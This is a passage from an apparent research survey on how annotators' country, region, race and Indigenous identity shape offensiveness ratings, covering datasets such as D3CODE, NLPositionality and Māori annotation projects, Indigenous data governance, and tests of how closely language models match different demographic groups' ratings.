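This is the number of equally sized countries that would give the same chance of a match. The table below groups PRISM and PRISM-X participants by birthplace. It also includes D3CODE, a dataset of offensiveness ratings that Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) built to compare regions.

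| Pool | People | Countries named | Effective number of countries | Countries with 100 or more people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 74 | 9.6 | 2 |
| PRISM-X | 530 | 51 | 9.0 | 2 |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 21 | 16.6 | 19 |

D3CODE has fewer than a third as many countries as PRISM, but it is much better for comparing them.

### Offensiveness ratings in 21 countries

For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues recruited at least 500 people in each of eight regions. They set limits so that no region's pool was too young or too heavily male or female. All raters had to read English well, because the 4,554 comments came from two English-language datasets made by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. The original annotators had probably disagreed about half of the comments. Another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the rest expressed moral sentiments.

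Each person rated 35 of these comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", along with five plainly harmless test comments. Anyone who called a test comment offensive was excluded. At least three people from each region rated each comment. The last column of the table gives the ratio of agreement within a region to agreement with people outside it, the same measure Prabhakaran and colleagues used for racial groups.

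| Region | Raters | Countries | Agreement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab Culture | 516 | UAE 234, Egypt 225, Qatar 57 | 1.17 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | 554 | India 444, Singapore 110 | 1.04 |
| Latin America | 549 | Brazil 237, Mexico 163, Argentina 149 | 1.15 |
| North America | 551 | Canada 378, United States 173 | 1.31 |
| Oceania | 517 | New Zealand 333, Australia 184 | 1.15 |
| Sinosphere | 540 | Vietnam 221, China 176, Japan 100, South Korea 43 | 1.00 |
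| Sub-Saharan Africa | 530 | Nigeria 366, Ghana 164 | 1.36 |
| Western Europe | 552 | United Kingdom 305, Netherlands 138, Germany 109 | 1.22 |

Seven of the eight ratios are above 1, so people in most regions agreed with each other somewhat more than with outsiders. But agreement within every region was very low, between 0.09 and 0.14. People in the Sinosphere, which groups Vietnam with China, Japan and South Korea, showed no sign of a shared view.

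*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared average offensiveness ratings across eight regions. The averages were lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (both 0.80) and highest in Arab Culture (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), on a scale that seems to have started at zero. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the differences remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender or social status. Giving half of the raters a definition of extremely offensive language narrowed the gaps between regions only slightly.

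The largest regional gap, 0.39 points, is about twice the gap between Black and Asian raters in POPQUORN. But region explained only 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. As with race, groups can differ clearly on average even though group membership is a weak predictor of any one person's ratings.

Because individual raters differ so much, comparisons also need more of them. The earlier estimate of 105 raters per group assumed that people's general tendencies had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In D3CODE, these tendencies account for 39.5% of the variation, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Reliably detecting a 0.2-point gap between two countries would therefore take roughly 280 raters from each. Only India, Canada, Nigeria, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have that many, though the regions are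 large enough to compare.

### Differences hidden by regional averages

Country explained four times as much variation as region, which suggests the regions are rather loose groupings. Raters in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2, while those in China averaged below 0.6. Since Latin America averaged 1.13, Mexican raters probably averaged below 1. By the same reasoning, the Sinosphere without China would average about 0.9 or more, higher than Oceania.

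China's low ratings may reflect Chinese norms or just the makeup of the rater pool. Two thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50, an unusually high share. The regional differences remained when China was excluded. The researchers also tested whether raters in countries culturally closer to the United States found comments less offensive. The association was not significant with China included (p = 0.18) but became significant without it (p = 0.005). With only 21 countries, one unusual pool can determine whether such a test finds a significant association.

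Moral values accounted for part of the regional differences. The raters completed a questionnaire on six kinds of moral concern, and those who scored a point higher than their country's average on care for others rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The country's average score had no significant effect. Sap and colleagues similarly found that raters' beliefs predicted their ratings better than their race did.

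D3CODE is much less informative about individual comments than about regions. Each comment has about four ratings from each region and fewer from each country, with averages of 1.7 from Egypt, 1.3 from the United States and 0.3 from South Korea. Davani and colleagues list comments that half of the regions labelled offensive and half did not, such as one complaining about transgender athletes. With so few ratings per region, some of these splits would disappear if other people rated the same comments.

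The use of English-language comments also limits the comparison. People in Cairo and Hanoi who read English well enough to take part are unlikely to be typical of their cities, and the comments seldom concern their countries' politics, celebrations or local insults. Surprisingly, raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe were the most likely to say that they did not understand a comment, doing so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Perhaps people elsewhere were more reluctant to choose that answer and guessed instead. The researchers excluded "did not understand" answers from the analysis, but any guesses remained.

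### India and the United States in DICES-990

DICES-990 covers only two countries but has many more ratings per item than D3CODE. Its 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States gave each conversation 60 to 70 ratings, very roughly 30 from each country. That is enough to compare how Indian and American raters divide on a particular conversation, while D3CODE's three or four ratings per region are too few.

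To save space, Aroyo and colleagues focused their paper on DICES-350 and left most of the comparison of countries to users of the released data. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well language models simulate human behaviour, groups the raters in four ways: by country, age, gender and education.

A gap between the two pools could have several causes besides national norms. The provocative conversations were in English and often touched on race or politics. A rater in India may miss an American racial reference or find it less upsetting, but neither response is strong evidence of how that rater would judge a remark about caste or religion in India. A fairer comparison would also have American raters judge conversations written in India.

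### Volunteers re-rate existing datasets

Most older datasets have no raters from most countries. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, worked around this by collecting new ratings for 300 items from Social Chemistry, a dataset about whether everyday actions are socially acceptable, and 300 from Dynahate, a dataset of hate speech. Volunteers rated the items on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. They could see how their answers compared with those of an AI system and of people like them. The study collected 16,299 ratings from 1,096 people in 87 countries.

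The researchers averaged each group's ratings of an item and correlated the averages with the dataset's original labels. They concluded that both datasets matched Western, White, college-educated and younger people best. By country, the correlation was highest for volunteers who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, at 0.76 for social acceptability and 0.70 for hate speech.

Those volunteers also supplied about three quarters of the ratings, which alone raises their correlation, as it did for White raters in the comparison of POPQUORN with Ruddit. The table therefore also shows the correlation expected if every group's views were as close to the labels as the English-speaking group's. The calculation uses the same formula as for POPQUORN, treats the English-speaking group's alphas (0.51 and 0.40) as the reliability of a single rating, and assumes that ratings were distributed randomly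 across items.

| Where volunteers had lived longest | Acceptability: ratings | Observed | Expected | Hate speech: ratings | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | – | 4,025 | 0.70 | – |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 154 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 54 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 387 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
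| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 183 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 116 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 139 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 234 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 65 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

For social acceptability, three groups are within 0.01 of the expected figure, the Confucian and Baltic groups are well above it, and only Latin American volunteers are far below it. The English-speaking group's lead over most of the others could therefore be due entirely to its larger number of ratings.

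The hate speech results are better evidence of a real difference, since all eight groups fall below the expected correlation. But volunteers in the four groups outside Europe also agreed less with one another. Calculating their expected correlations from their own alphas would lower them to between 0.34 and 0.40 and remove almost all of the shortfall. The four continental European groups would still match the labels less well than expected. This is consistent with a dataset whose annotators were mostly British, but not with a simple divide between Western countries and the rest.

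Santy and colleagues also observed that the datasets' labels tended to match the ratings of people who resembled the original annotators. This pattern fits Social Chemistry by country, since its annotators were mostly American, but less well by age. Most of the annotators were in their thirties, yet the labels correlated better with volunteers aged 20 to 30 (0.74) than with those aged 30 to 40 (0.66). The younger group supplied nearly five times as many ratings.

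The published group sizes are numbers of ratings, not people. Based on the average number of ratings per volunteer, the Latin American results come from about 15 people for social acceptability and about six for hate speech. All of the volunteers chose to visit an English-language research website in their spare time, and those from countries where few people speak English are probably not typical of their countries. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would make the averages more stable but no more representative.

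D3CODE, by contrast, has similar numbers of ratings from each region. Davani and colleagues compared each region's majority votes with the original Jigsaw labels. The match was best, though still weak, for Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Western Europe, and worst for the Sinosphere and Oceania. An English-language dataset therefore does not necessarily reflect the views of English-speaking countries such as Australia and New Zealand. The researchers suggest that crowdsourcing companies recruit many workers in poorer countries, whose judgements end up in the labels. Raters in Oceania and the Sinosphere also called few comments offensive, and this lack of variation may have lowered the correlations.

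### Birthplace, residence and nationality

The datasets use different definitions of where a rater is from. D3CODE uses country of residence, and DICES-990 uses the country where its makers recruited the rater. PRISM records both birthplace and residence but groups people by region of birth. Santy and colleagues asked volunteers where they lived and where they had lived longest. The second answer comes closer to where a person learned their norms.

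A dataset's coverage can depend on whether participants are counted by birthplace or by residence. PRISM had 19 participants born in Nigeria and nine born in India, but none living in either country. A company testing a chatbot for users in Lagos could therefore use PRISM to learn only about Nigerian emigrants. Of the 60 participants born in Asia, at most 18 lived there, all in Japan or South Korea. Screening should have prevented these mismatches, but 179 participants reported different countries of birth and residence in the survey, apparently because their Prolific profiles were wrong or out of date.

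Grouping volunteers by where they live now instead of where they have lived longest can also reverse a result. The correlation with Dynahate's labels was 0.34 among volunteers who had lived longest in West and South Asia, but 0.77 among those living there at the time, the highest for any region. Santy and colleagues cite the 0.77 as an example of high alignment, but it comes from 21 ratings, or about two people.

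Nationality differs from residence, since a person can hold citizenship in a country they have never lived in, or live in a country for decades without becoming a citizen. None of the comparisons in this section groups raters by citizenship. Citizenship would suit a question about the views of a country's voters, but it is a poor guide to which insults a person grew up hearing. Birthplace is also a poor guide for anyone who moved as a small child. If a dataset records birthplace, residence, length of residence and first language, later users can choose the measure that fits their question.

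### What a national sample misses

Even a large national sample can leave out most of a country's internal variety. Davani and colleagues say that none of the 21 countries in D3CODE is culturally uniform. They give India's many subcultures as an example, and point out that calling Australia "Western" erases its Aboriginal cultures. They analysed only categories that people recognise in all 21 countries, so they left out caste, which could plausibly affect what an Indian rater finds offensive.

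If recruitment were random, a community that makes up 2% of India's population would have about nine members among D3CODE's 444 Indian raters and two among the 93 in DICES-990. But online panels attract people with internet access, spare time and, in these studies, good English. Communities where any of these is scarce may have no members in the pool, and the dataset would not show that they were missing unless raters were asked which community they belong to.

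Some of the 39.5% of variation that D3CODE attributes to individuals may reflect differences between groups within countries. Two Indian raters may disagree about a comment because of temperament, or because they come from different castes, religions or states. Without data on these groups, an analysis counts both kinds of disagreement as individual variation.

Kirk and colleagues matched PRISM's British and American samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on where in the country participants lived. A sample could therefore meet every quota with few people from Wales or the rural South. Samples of 300 are also too small to fill every combination of age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues calculate that an exactly proportional sample of that size would include 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. They advise future studies to recruit more people and to control for politics,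 education and income.

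## Indigenous communities as annotators

General-purpose pools contain so few Indigenous raters that anyone who wants their ratings has to recruit them separately. Few published projects have done so for social judgements. Most of the evidence comes from case studies, and several of these are about speech recognition or cultural knowledge.

### Three annotators in New Zealand

*Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to build a test of how language models write about New Zealand's ethnic groups. Most existing tests of this kind used American categories. About 17% of New Zealand's five million people are Māori, the country's Indigenous people, and roughly 70% are of European descent.

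The team combined ten sentence openings, such as "was known for" and "had a part-time job as", with ten descriptions of people, four European, four Māori and two Pacific. They used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to continue these prompts, then checked its output for repetition and gibberish before giving the annotators 285 texts.

Three annotators independently labelled each text's regard for the person's group (how it portrays the group, whatever its overall tone) as positive, negative, neutral or unclear. All three were men aged 20 to 40 with at least a master's degree and some knowledge of language models, and one was Māori. The paper mentions no Pacific annotator, although a fifth of the prompts were about Pacific people.

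All three annotators chose the same label for 96 of the 285 texts (34%). On each of the other 189, at most one of the three pairs of annotators can have agreed, so average pairwise agreement was between 34% and 56%. Even 56% agreement gives a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of no more than about 0.41.

Much of the disagreement seems to have come from the task. The annotators had a definition of regard and two easy examples, which did not show how to label a text that called someone "very nice" and then mentioned contact with the police. They also had to decide whether a job conveys regard. Labelling "doctor" as positive and "janitor" as negative would have built prejudice against poorer workers into a test meant to measure prejudice. A statement that Māori people can read and write sounds positive, but the annotators felt it had wider social implications.

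The three annotators agreed more easily about crime, which was the reason for 25 of the 41 texts they all labelled negative. Among the 96 texts they agreed on, positive labels outnumbered negative ones for Māori and Pacific people, while the numbers were about equal for Europeans. This is poor evidence that GPT-2 favoured Māori people, because it leaves out the two thirds of texts on which the annotators did not all agree. The model also often described Māori and Pacific people as labourers, but hardly ever as police or security workers.

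Yogarajan and colleagues had planned to test several models but reconsidered because the labels varied so much. They also decided that it would be unethical to release the full dataset at that stage. They suggest an aptitude test for annotators, more standardised instructions, and at least two groups of annotators, each including a member of the minority. The study is good evidence that a bias test is hard to write, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Māori and European New Zealanders judge such texts differently.

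### What one annotator can represent

If the Māori annotator had labelled more texts negative than the other two did, the difference could have reflected a view that many Māori people share, or his own temperament, politics or reading of the instructions. No analysis can tell these explanations apart with only one Māori annotator, however many texts he labels.

Under the earlier assumptions about a five-point scale, the gap between one person's average rating and the average for two others would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points even if groups had identical views. That is as large as the biggest racial gap in POPQUORN. The paper's recommendation would add a second Māori annotator, which would give a first indication of how much members of the group differ. But under the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the group's average would be ±4.5 points, which is wider than the scale.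 A proportional sample of New Zealanders would need about 620 people to include 105 who are Māori.

The method of combining labels also affects how much the Māori annotator's judgement counts. Under a majority vote, the other two annotators can always overrule him. Keeping only unanimous labels lets him block any label he disagrees with, but it also discards every text in which he alone saw a problem. Any such texts are among the 189 left out of the agreed set.

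A single well-informed annotator may be enough to establish what a text refers to. For example, one text describes a Māori person who earned money by selling land to white people, and a New Zealander who knows the history of Māori land loss can explain why that is a sensitive subject. But finding out how reactions vary within a community takes many annotators.

A later New Zealand project, *LIBRA* (2025), used 367,384 news articles and broadcast transcripts from local media to build a bias test covering eight target groups. Local text can show whether a model handles New Zealand English and its many Māori loanwords, but journalists' writing about Māori people is no substitute for Māori people's own judgements.

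### Why ordinary recruitment falls short

Online platforms supply many of the raters in the datasets described so far, but they reach few Indigenous people. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages, reports that annotators for these languages were unavailable on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In Canada, only about 40% of First Nations communities have high-speed internet, according to a report cited in CCDI's *Indigenous sovereignty and DEIA in the ecosystem of AI*. That figure is a share of communities rather than people, and many First Nations people live in cities, but an online sample would still tend to miss those in remote places.

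The choice of language restricts recruitment further. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues) estimates that 190,000 people can hold a conversation in Māori and that 71,000 speak it very well. A study in English could recruit from nearly the whole Māori population, but it would not test how people judge remarks in Māori, or in the mix of Māori and English that many New Zealanders use.

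A single "Indigenous" label also covers many different peoples. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) cites a United Nations estimate of more than 370 million Indigenous people in over 5,000 distinct cultures. Recruiting 105 raters from each culture would take more than half a million people, so researchers have to choose particular nations.

A small community needs somewhat fewer raters than a large one, but they are much harder to recruit. By the earlier estimate, a group needs 53 raters to detect a 0.2-point difference from a comparison group whose average is already known. In a community of 100 adults, about 35 would be enough, because sampling a large share of a population leaves less uncertainty about its average. But 35 people are over a third of the adults, and no outside team could enlist that many without the community's support.

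Speakers of a language may also lack the authority to judge on their community's behalf. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026), a guide written with the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project, lists questions for technology companies, including how they verify that the Indigenous speakers they work with have a mandate to share or check information that belongs to their community. A mandate matters most when a few people approve a translation or a cultural fact for everyone, and less when raters give only their own reactions, as long as nobody presents those reactions as the nation's position.

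### Projects that recruit from communities

The most detailed example of an evaluation under Indigenous control is Te Taumata, a speech recognition benchmark described by Duncan and colleagues at Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand. It tests transcription, which usually has a right answer, rather than social judgement, but its developers had to settle many of the same questions about whose language counts.

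One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed the result. When the audio was hard to make out, the two discussed it and agreed on a label. This procedure suits transcription, but if annotators were judging offensiveness, it would erase the disagreement that a researcher wants to measure. The recordings feature 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930, whose way of speaking the station wants to restore.

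The station compared its benchmark with the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used multilingual speech test.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Unique sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Unique words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Source | The station's archive and community gatherings | Translated Wikipedia sentences |

Duncan and colleagues judged that two of the four FLEURS speakers had poor pronunciation. They also found grammatical mistakes typical of learners, and a translator had used a word for physical or emotional weight to describe heavy traffic. As the station's own model improved on the elderly native speakers, its results on FLEURS got worse, so a developer who trusted FLEURS would have concluded that the model was deteriorating.

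Te Hiku Media keeps the benchmark private to protect the community's sovereignty over its language. Community control does not guarantee a balanced sample, however. Te Hiku Media's data favours the dialect of the far north, and 10 of the 13 speakers in the bilingual recordings are men, partly because men do most of the speaking at the gatherings where the station found people switching naturally between languages.

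Several newer projects use local people to check or label material:

- Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, built a test from Igbo cultural sources in six domains, which native speakers verified. They found that models could write fluent Igbo without knowing much about Igbo culture.
- *AfriHate*'s makers trained native speakers to label tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral. Most tweets have three or four labels, which the makers merged by majority vote. That is enough for training a classifier but too few to describe how speakers' reactions to a tweet vary.
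- *IKTRACE* (2026), a system for finding Indigenous knowledge in academic papers, had three experts who work closely with Indigenous communities review 105 of its outputs. They judged 82 of them useful for communities. Each expert reviewed a different set of 35, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed. The team plans validation led by communities themselves as the next phase.

Who counts as Indigenous varies between these projects. The Igbo are one of Nigeria's largest peoples, and recruiting enough of them is a different task from recruiting the citizens of a small Native American nation. The two projects in African languages show that researchers can find raters outside the usual platforms. None of the projects tests whether Indigenous and non-Indigenous people rate the same material differently.

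### The CARE principles

Some Indigenous scholars and organisations object to datasets that recruit Indigenous people but leave all the decisions to outsiders. They base this objection on Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have rights over data about themselves, their territories and their ways of life. First Nations in Canada set out an early version in the 1990s as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession).

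In November 2018, a workshop in Botswana drafted an international version, the CARE principles. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* presents them as a complement to the FAIR principles of open science, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The FAIR principles encourage sharing but do not address who holds power over the data or how they obtained it.

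The right-hand column below applies each principle to a dataset of ratings. It is an interpretation, since the principles do not mention annotation.

| Principle | Meaning | Possible application to ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples should gain from the data | The community gets the results in a form it can use, for example to choose a chatbot for its schools |
| Authority to control | Indigenous peoples decide how to govern their data, and take part in decisions about data that others hold | The community approves the questions, the release and later uses |
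| Responsibility | Data users build respectful relationships and invest in the community's skills and languages | The project trains and pays local staff |
| Ethics | Indigenous peoples assess the benefits, harms and future uses | The community decides whether the results justify exposing its members to abusive comments |

Carroll and colleagues define Indigenous data to include data that Indigenous people generate as well as data about them, so an Indigenous rater's scores count as Indigenous data even if the comments being rated have nothing to do with Indigenous life. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) adds that the CARE principles apply to data already collected and are a minimum standard. Where a people has its own rules, those come first. It lists examples from Māori, Aboriginal, First Nations, Inuit and Sámi organisations, and from the Karuk Tribe in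 the United States.

The principles are hard to apply to anonymous online pools. PRISM's eight Indigenous participants each agreed to take part as individuals, and no obvious body could govern their scores collectively. An Indigenous person in a city may want to rate comments without asking a tribal government, and may disagree with its leaders about what is offensive. Collective control is easiest to justify when a dataset is presented as representing a particular nation, because that claim affects people who never took part.

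### Inclusion without control

Critics call data collection extractive when outsiders take something valuable from a community that has no say in what happens to it. Pine gives the example of Meta, which built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages in Canada from recordings scraped from another organisation's website, apparently against that organisation's terms. Meta released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used.

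Ratings carry similar risks, even if the raters consent and receive fair pay. A company could use them to advertise a product as culturally safe even when the community opposes it. Someone who wanted to hurt the community could also use ratings collected for content moderation to learn which remarks its members find most hurtful.

The opposing argument is that staying out of datasets has disadvantages too. If nobody from a community rates a model's output, a developer can report good average scores without detecting that the model fails that community. Pine describes how US emergency services sent Alaska Native communities disaster information in their own languages that was unintelligible, probably because a machine had translated it. A few fluent speakers could have caught the problem before anyone needed help. AI companies are also unlikely to wait for communities to take part. In BetaKit's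 *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, the researcher Tsosie says that the community's data is "already on this pathway" and that the question is whether the community governs what it becomes.

The second argument strongly supports evaluation but gives little support for letting outsiders set its terms. Recruiting a handful of Indigenous people through a general platform would carry most of the risks of extraction and measure very little. A sample large enough to detect a difference would usually need the community's cooperation, which gives the community some bargaining power. Pine's guide does not reject evaluation either. It includes questions for companies about whether qualified Indigenous speakers review their models before release and what happens when a community objects.

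A community may also decide against having a dataset. Its views would then remain unmeasured, and a developer could not honestly claim that a model works well for it. Recording the refusal would at least distinguish this gap from cases where nobody asked the community.

### What data statements took from this work

A data statement is a document that describes a language dataset and the people behind it. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present the third version of the format in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. This version grew out of a dissertation, *Language Dataset Documentation Design* (McMillan-Major, 2023), which sought lessons from Deaf and Indigenous communities. Earlier versions were mainly for describing datasets, while the third is also for planning them and treats the communities whose language a dataset contains as participants in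 the decisions.

Several of the guide's recommendations apply directly to Indigenous annotators. Under the guide, dataset makers should use demographic categories that the community itself has determined, which could mean recording a person's nation instead of ticking "Indigenous". They should also ask community partners how they want to be credited, publish the documentation in the dataset's language, state whether local institutions carried out any ethics review, and set up a process for removing data on request.

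For data of significant cultural value, the guide tells dataset makers to work out the licence with the community. It suggests Traditional Knowledge labels, which communities can attach to their material, and cites Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence as a model. For signed languages, it warns that blurring a person's face to protect their identity can remove part of what they are saying, so restricting access may be the better protection. Projects that a community leads or helps to design can use a companion toolkit, which McMillan-Major presents in *Collaborative Discussions for the Documentation and Design of Linguistic Archival Resources (C3DAR)*.

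The guide phrases its instruction to work with communities on licences as a requirement, but its advice on ethics review and data removal only as recommendations. Nobody enforces any of it, and a dataset's makers decide whether their data has enough cultural value for the licensing rule to apply.

One of the guide's privacy provisions conflicts with demographic-conditioned evaluation. The guide says to report annotators' demographics for the dataset as a whole rather than for each individual, and to use ranges when a community is small. In a pool with four raters from one small nation, age and gender could easily identify each of them. But if a public dataset doesn't link ratings to groups, other researchers can't calculate a score for any group.

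### Evaluation run by the community

A community could resolve that conflict by keeping the linked ratings and doing the scoring itself. It would choose the material and recruit the raters. A developer would supply a model or its output, and the community would publish a score for the group without releasing anyone's ratings. This would measure harms that now go undetected and leave the community in control of its members' ratings.

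Te Hiku Media already does something like this for speech. It has tested models from OpenAI and Meta on its private benchmark and published the error rates. Keeping the benchmark private also prevents developers from training their models on it.

In a less demanding arrangement, communities and outside researchers share decisions. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, an evaluation of health chatbots in India. Civil-society organisations and community members influenced what to test, how to build the test and how to score the answers. *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) extends the approach to 11 Indian languages. The project shows that community involvement can work on a fairly large scale, although it is not specifically an Indigenous project.

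Private scoring makes results harder to check. Outsiders cannot recalculate Te Hiku Media's error rates, and an organisation that tests its own model against competitors' models has an interest in the outcome. An independent auditor, perhaps from another Indigenous organisation, could inspect the ratings under an agreement without taking a copy. A community-run score would also need to come with the same details as any other score, including how many people rated each item and how much they disagreed.

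At POPQUORN's rates, paying 105 people to rate 50 comments each would cost about $270 in total. Most of the expense would be staff, secure storage, translation and the months of discussion needed to agree on what to ask. Communities with an organisation like Te Hiku Media, which has a large archive, its own data scientists and government funding, are much better placed to begin than those without one.

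## Tests of models against the groups that were counted

Few communities run their own evaluations, so most published comparisons of models with demographic groups use general-purpose pools. These comparisons cover the groups with more than a few raters in those pools, usually White, Black and Asian Americans. Most find that models' answers match those of White raters best. Telling a model to answer as a Black rater has often failed to bring its answers closer to those of Black raters, and has sometimes moved them further away.

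### Scoring the effect of a profile

In the largest of these comparisons, Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Eleven were base models and twelve were instruction-tuned. All but one of the instruction-tuned models had a matching base version, so the team could see what the extra training changed.

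Each question was multiple choice, with options A to E, and the team recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter, so one run produced a distribution of ratings. This method also leaves little room for refusals, and the five letters together accounted for at least 96.7% of the probability in every model.

The score, s, is the one defined earlier from the earth mover's distance. The effect of a profile is the change in that score:

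Δs = s (model with the profile, group's ratings) − s (model without a profile, group's ratings)

A positive Δs means that the profile brought the model closer to the group it names. The following example uses an invented comment rated on a five-point scale of offensiveness.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's ratings | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 1.7 | |
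| Model without a profile | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Model with the profile | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 2.4 | 0.825 |

Without the profile, the model's running totals differ from the group's by 0.1 at each of the first two points, so the distance is 0.2 and s is 1 − 0.2/4, or 0.95. With the profile, the gaps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.7 and s is 0.825. Δs is −0.125. The group rates the comment as more offensive than the model does without the profile. Adding the profile moved the model's answer in the right direction, but much too far.

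### Which raters models match by default

Without a profile, the models generally matched White raters better than Black raters. The average gap in s was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The smaller gap is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the model's probability by one point on the scale. The models matched men and women almost equally well. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, and most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

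Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closest to college-educated raters. On offensiveness, however, nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closest to people who had not gone beyond high school. The racial gap was also smallest on that task, at 0.023, and three of the twelve did not favour White raters over Black raters.

The racial gap shrank when every group had one rating per item, but it remained among instruction-tuned models. Occhipinti and colleagues also measured mode accuracy, which gives a model credit only if its most likely answer is the group's most common one. On this measure, the racial gaps among instruction-tuned models remained and were mostly larger.

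Mode accuracy is a good check on whether a model gains from spreading its probability widely, but it does not correct for small numbers of raters. Suppose 40% of a group would choose 1 and fewer would choose any other answer. A model that answers 1 will match a single randomly chosen member 40% of the time, but it will always match the whole group's most common answer. A group with more ratings per comment therefore looks easier to match. The one-rating control is better evidence of a real difference.

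Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, tested nine models on POPQUORN, measuring how far each model's answer was from a group's average rating of the same item. They summarise the models' answers as consistently closer to White raters' ratings. This was true of all nine models on politeness, but not on offensiveness, where six were significantly further from Black raters than from White raters, two showed no clear difference, and one, the small Tulu2-7B, was closer to Black raters.

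White raters' averages are again less noisy because they use more ratings. Under the earlier assumptions about how much raters vary, and if errors roughly follow a bell curve, this difference alone could add 0.14 to 0.19 points to a model's error for Black raters. Only FLAN-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a larger gap than that on offensiveness.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by comparing models with individual ratings instead of group averages. Its regression also includes a baseline for each rater, which the original POPQUORN analysis lacked. GPT-4o's ratings were further from those of Black raters than from those of White raters, by 0.22 points on offensiveness and 0.14 on politeness. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the differences were 0.19 and 0.15 points. The differences for Asian raters were small and not significant.

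This is the most convincing evidence that the models matched Black raters less well, but it doesn't quite establish that the models share White raters' views. If Black raters disagree with each other more than White raters do, any single answer will be further from their ratings on average, whatever its source. Schäfer and colleagues also note that demographics explained little of the variation in distance.

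The results for education are less reliable. The models' politeness ratings were 0.34 to 0.57 points closer to those of people with more schooling than to those of people who had not finished high school. But people who had not finished high school supplied only 76 of the 11,151 ratings in the sample, and there were probably only three or four of them.

The three studies together test more than 30 models, but they all use the POPQUORN raters. For offensiveness, every result about Black Americans comes from the same group of about 32 people. Testing another model against their ratings adds no evidence about Black Americans. If those raters were unusually strict, all three studies would share the error.

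### What happens when the model gets a profile

In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests, profiles helped 10 of the 11 base models, by an average of 0.014. They helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, hurt five and left two unchanged, so the average effect on this group was close to zero.

That average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Among instruction-tuned models, profiles helped for White raters and men, and hurt for Black raters, Asian raters and women. The largest loss was for Black raters (Δs = −0.033). On offensiveness, Δs was −0.074 for Black raters, −0.035 for Asian raters, −0.035 for women and −0.087 for Black women. No racial minority or gender group had a similar loss on politeness.

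Larger instruction-tuned models were better at matching people in general, with a correlation of 0.85 between size and s. But across all 23 models, size was almost uncorrelated with Δs (0.02). A model can improve its score for every group by interpreting the comments more accurately, without learning how the groups differ.

To measure the profiles' effect, the team compared how far a group's average rating lies from the average of all raters with how far the profile shifted the average rating of instruction-tuned models. Both are expressed on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.25 equals one point on the five-point scale.

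| Group | Offensiveness: raters' difference | Offensiveness: model's shift | Politeness: raters' difference | Politeness: model's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
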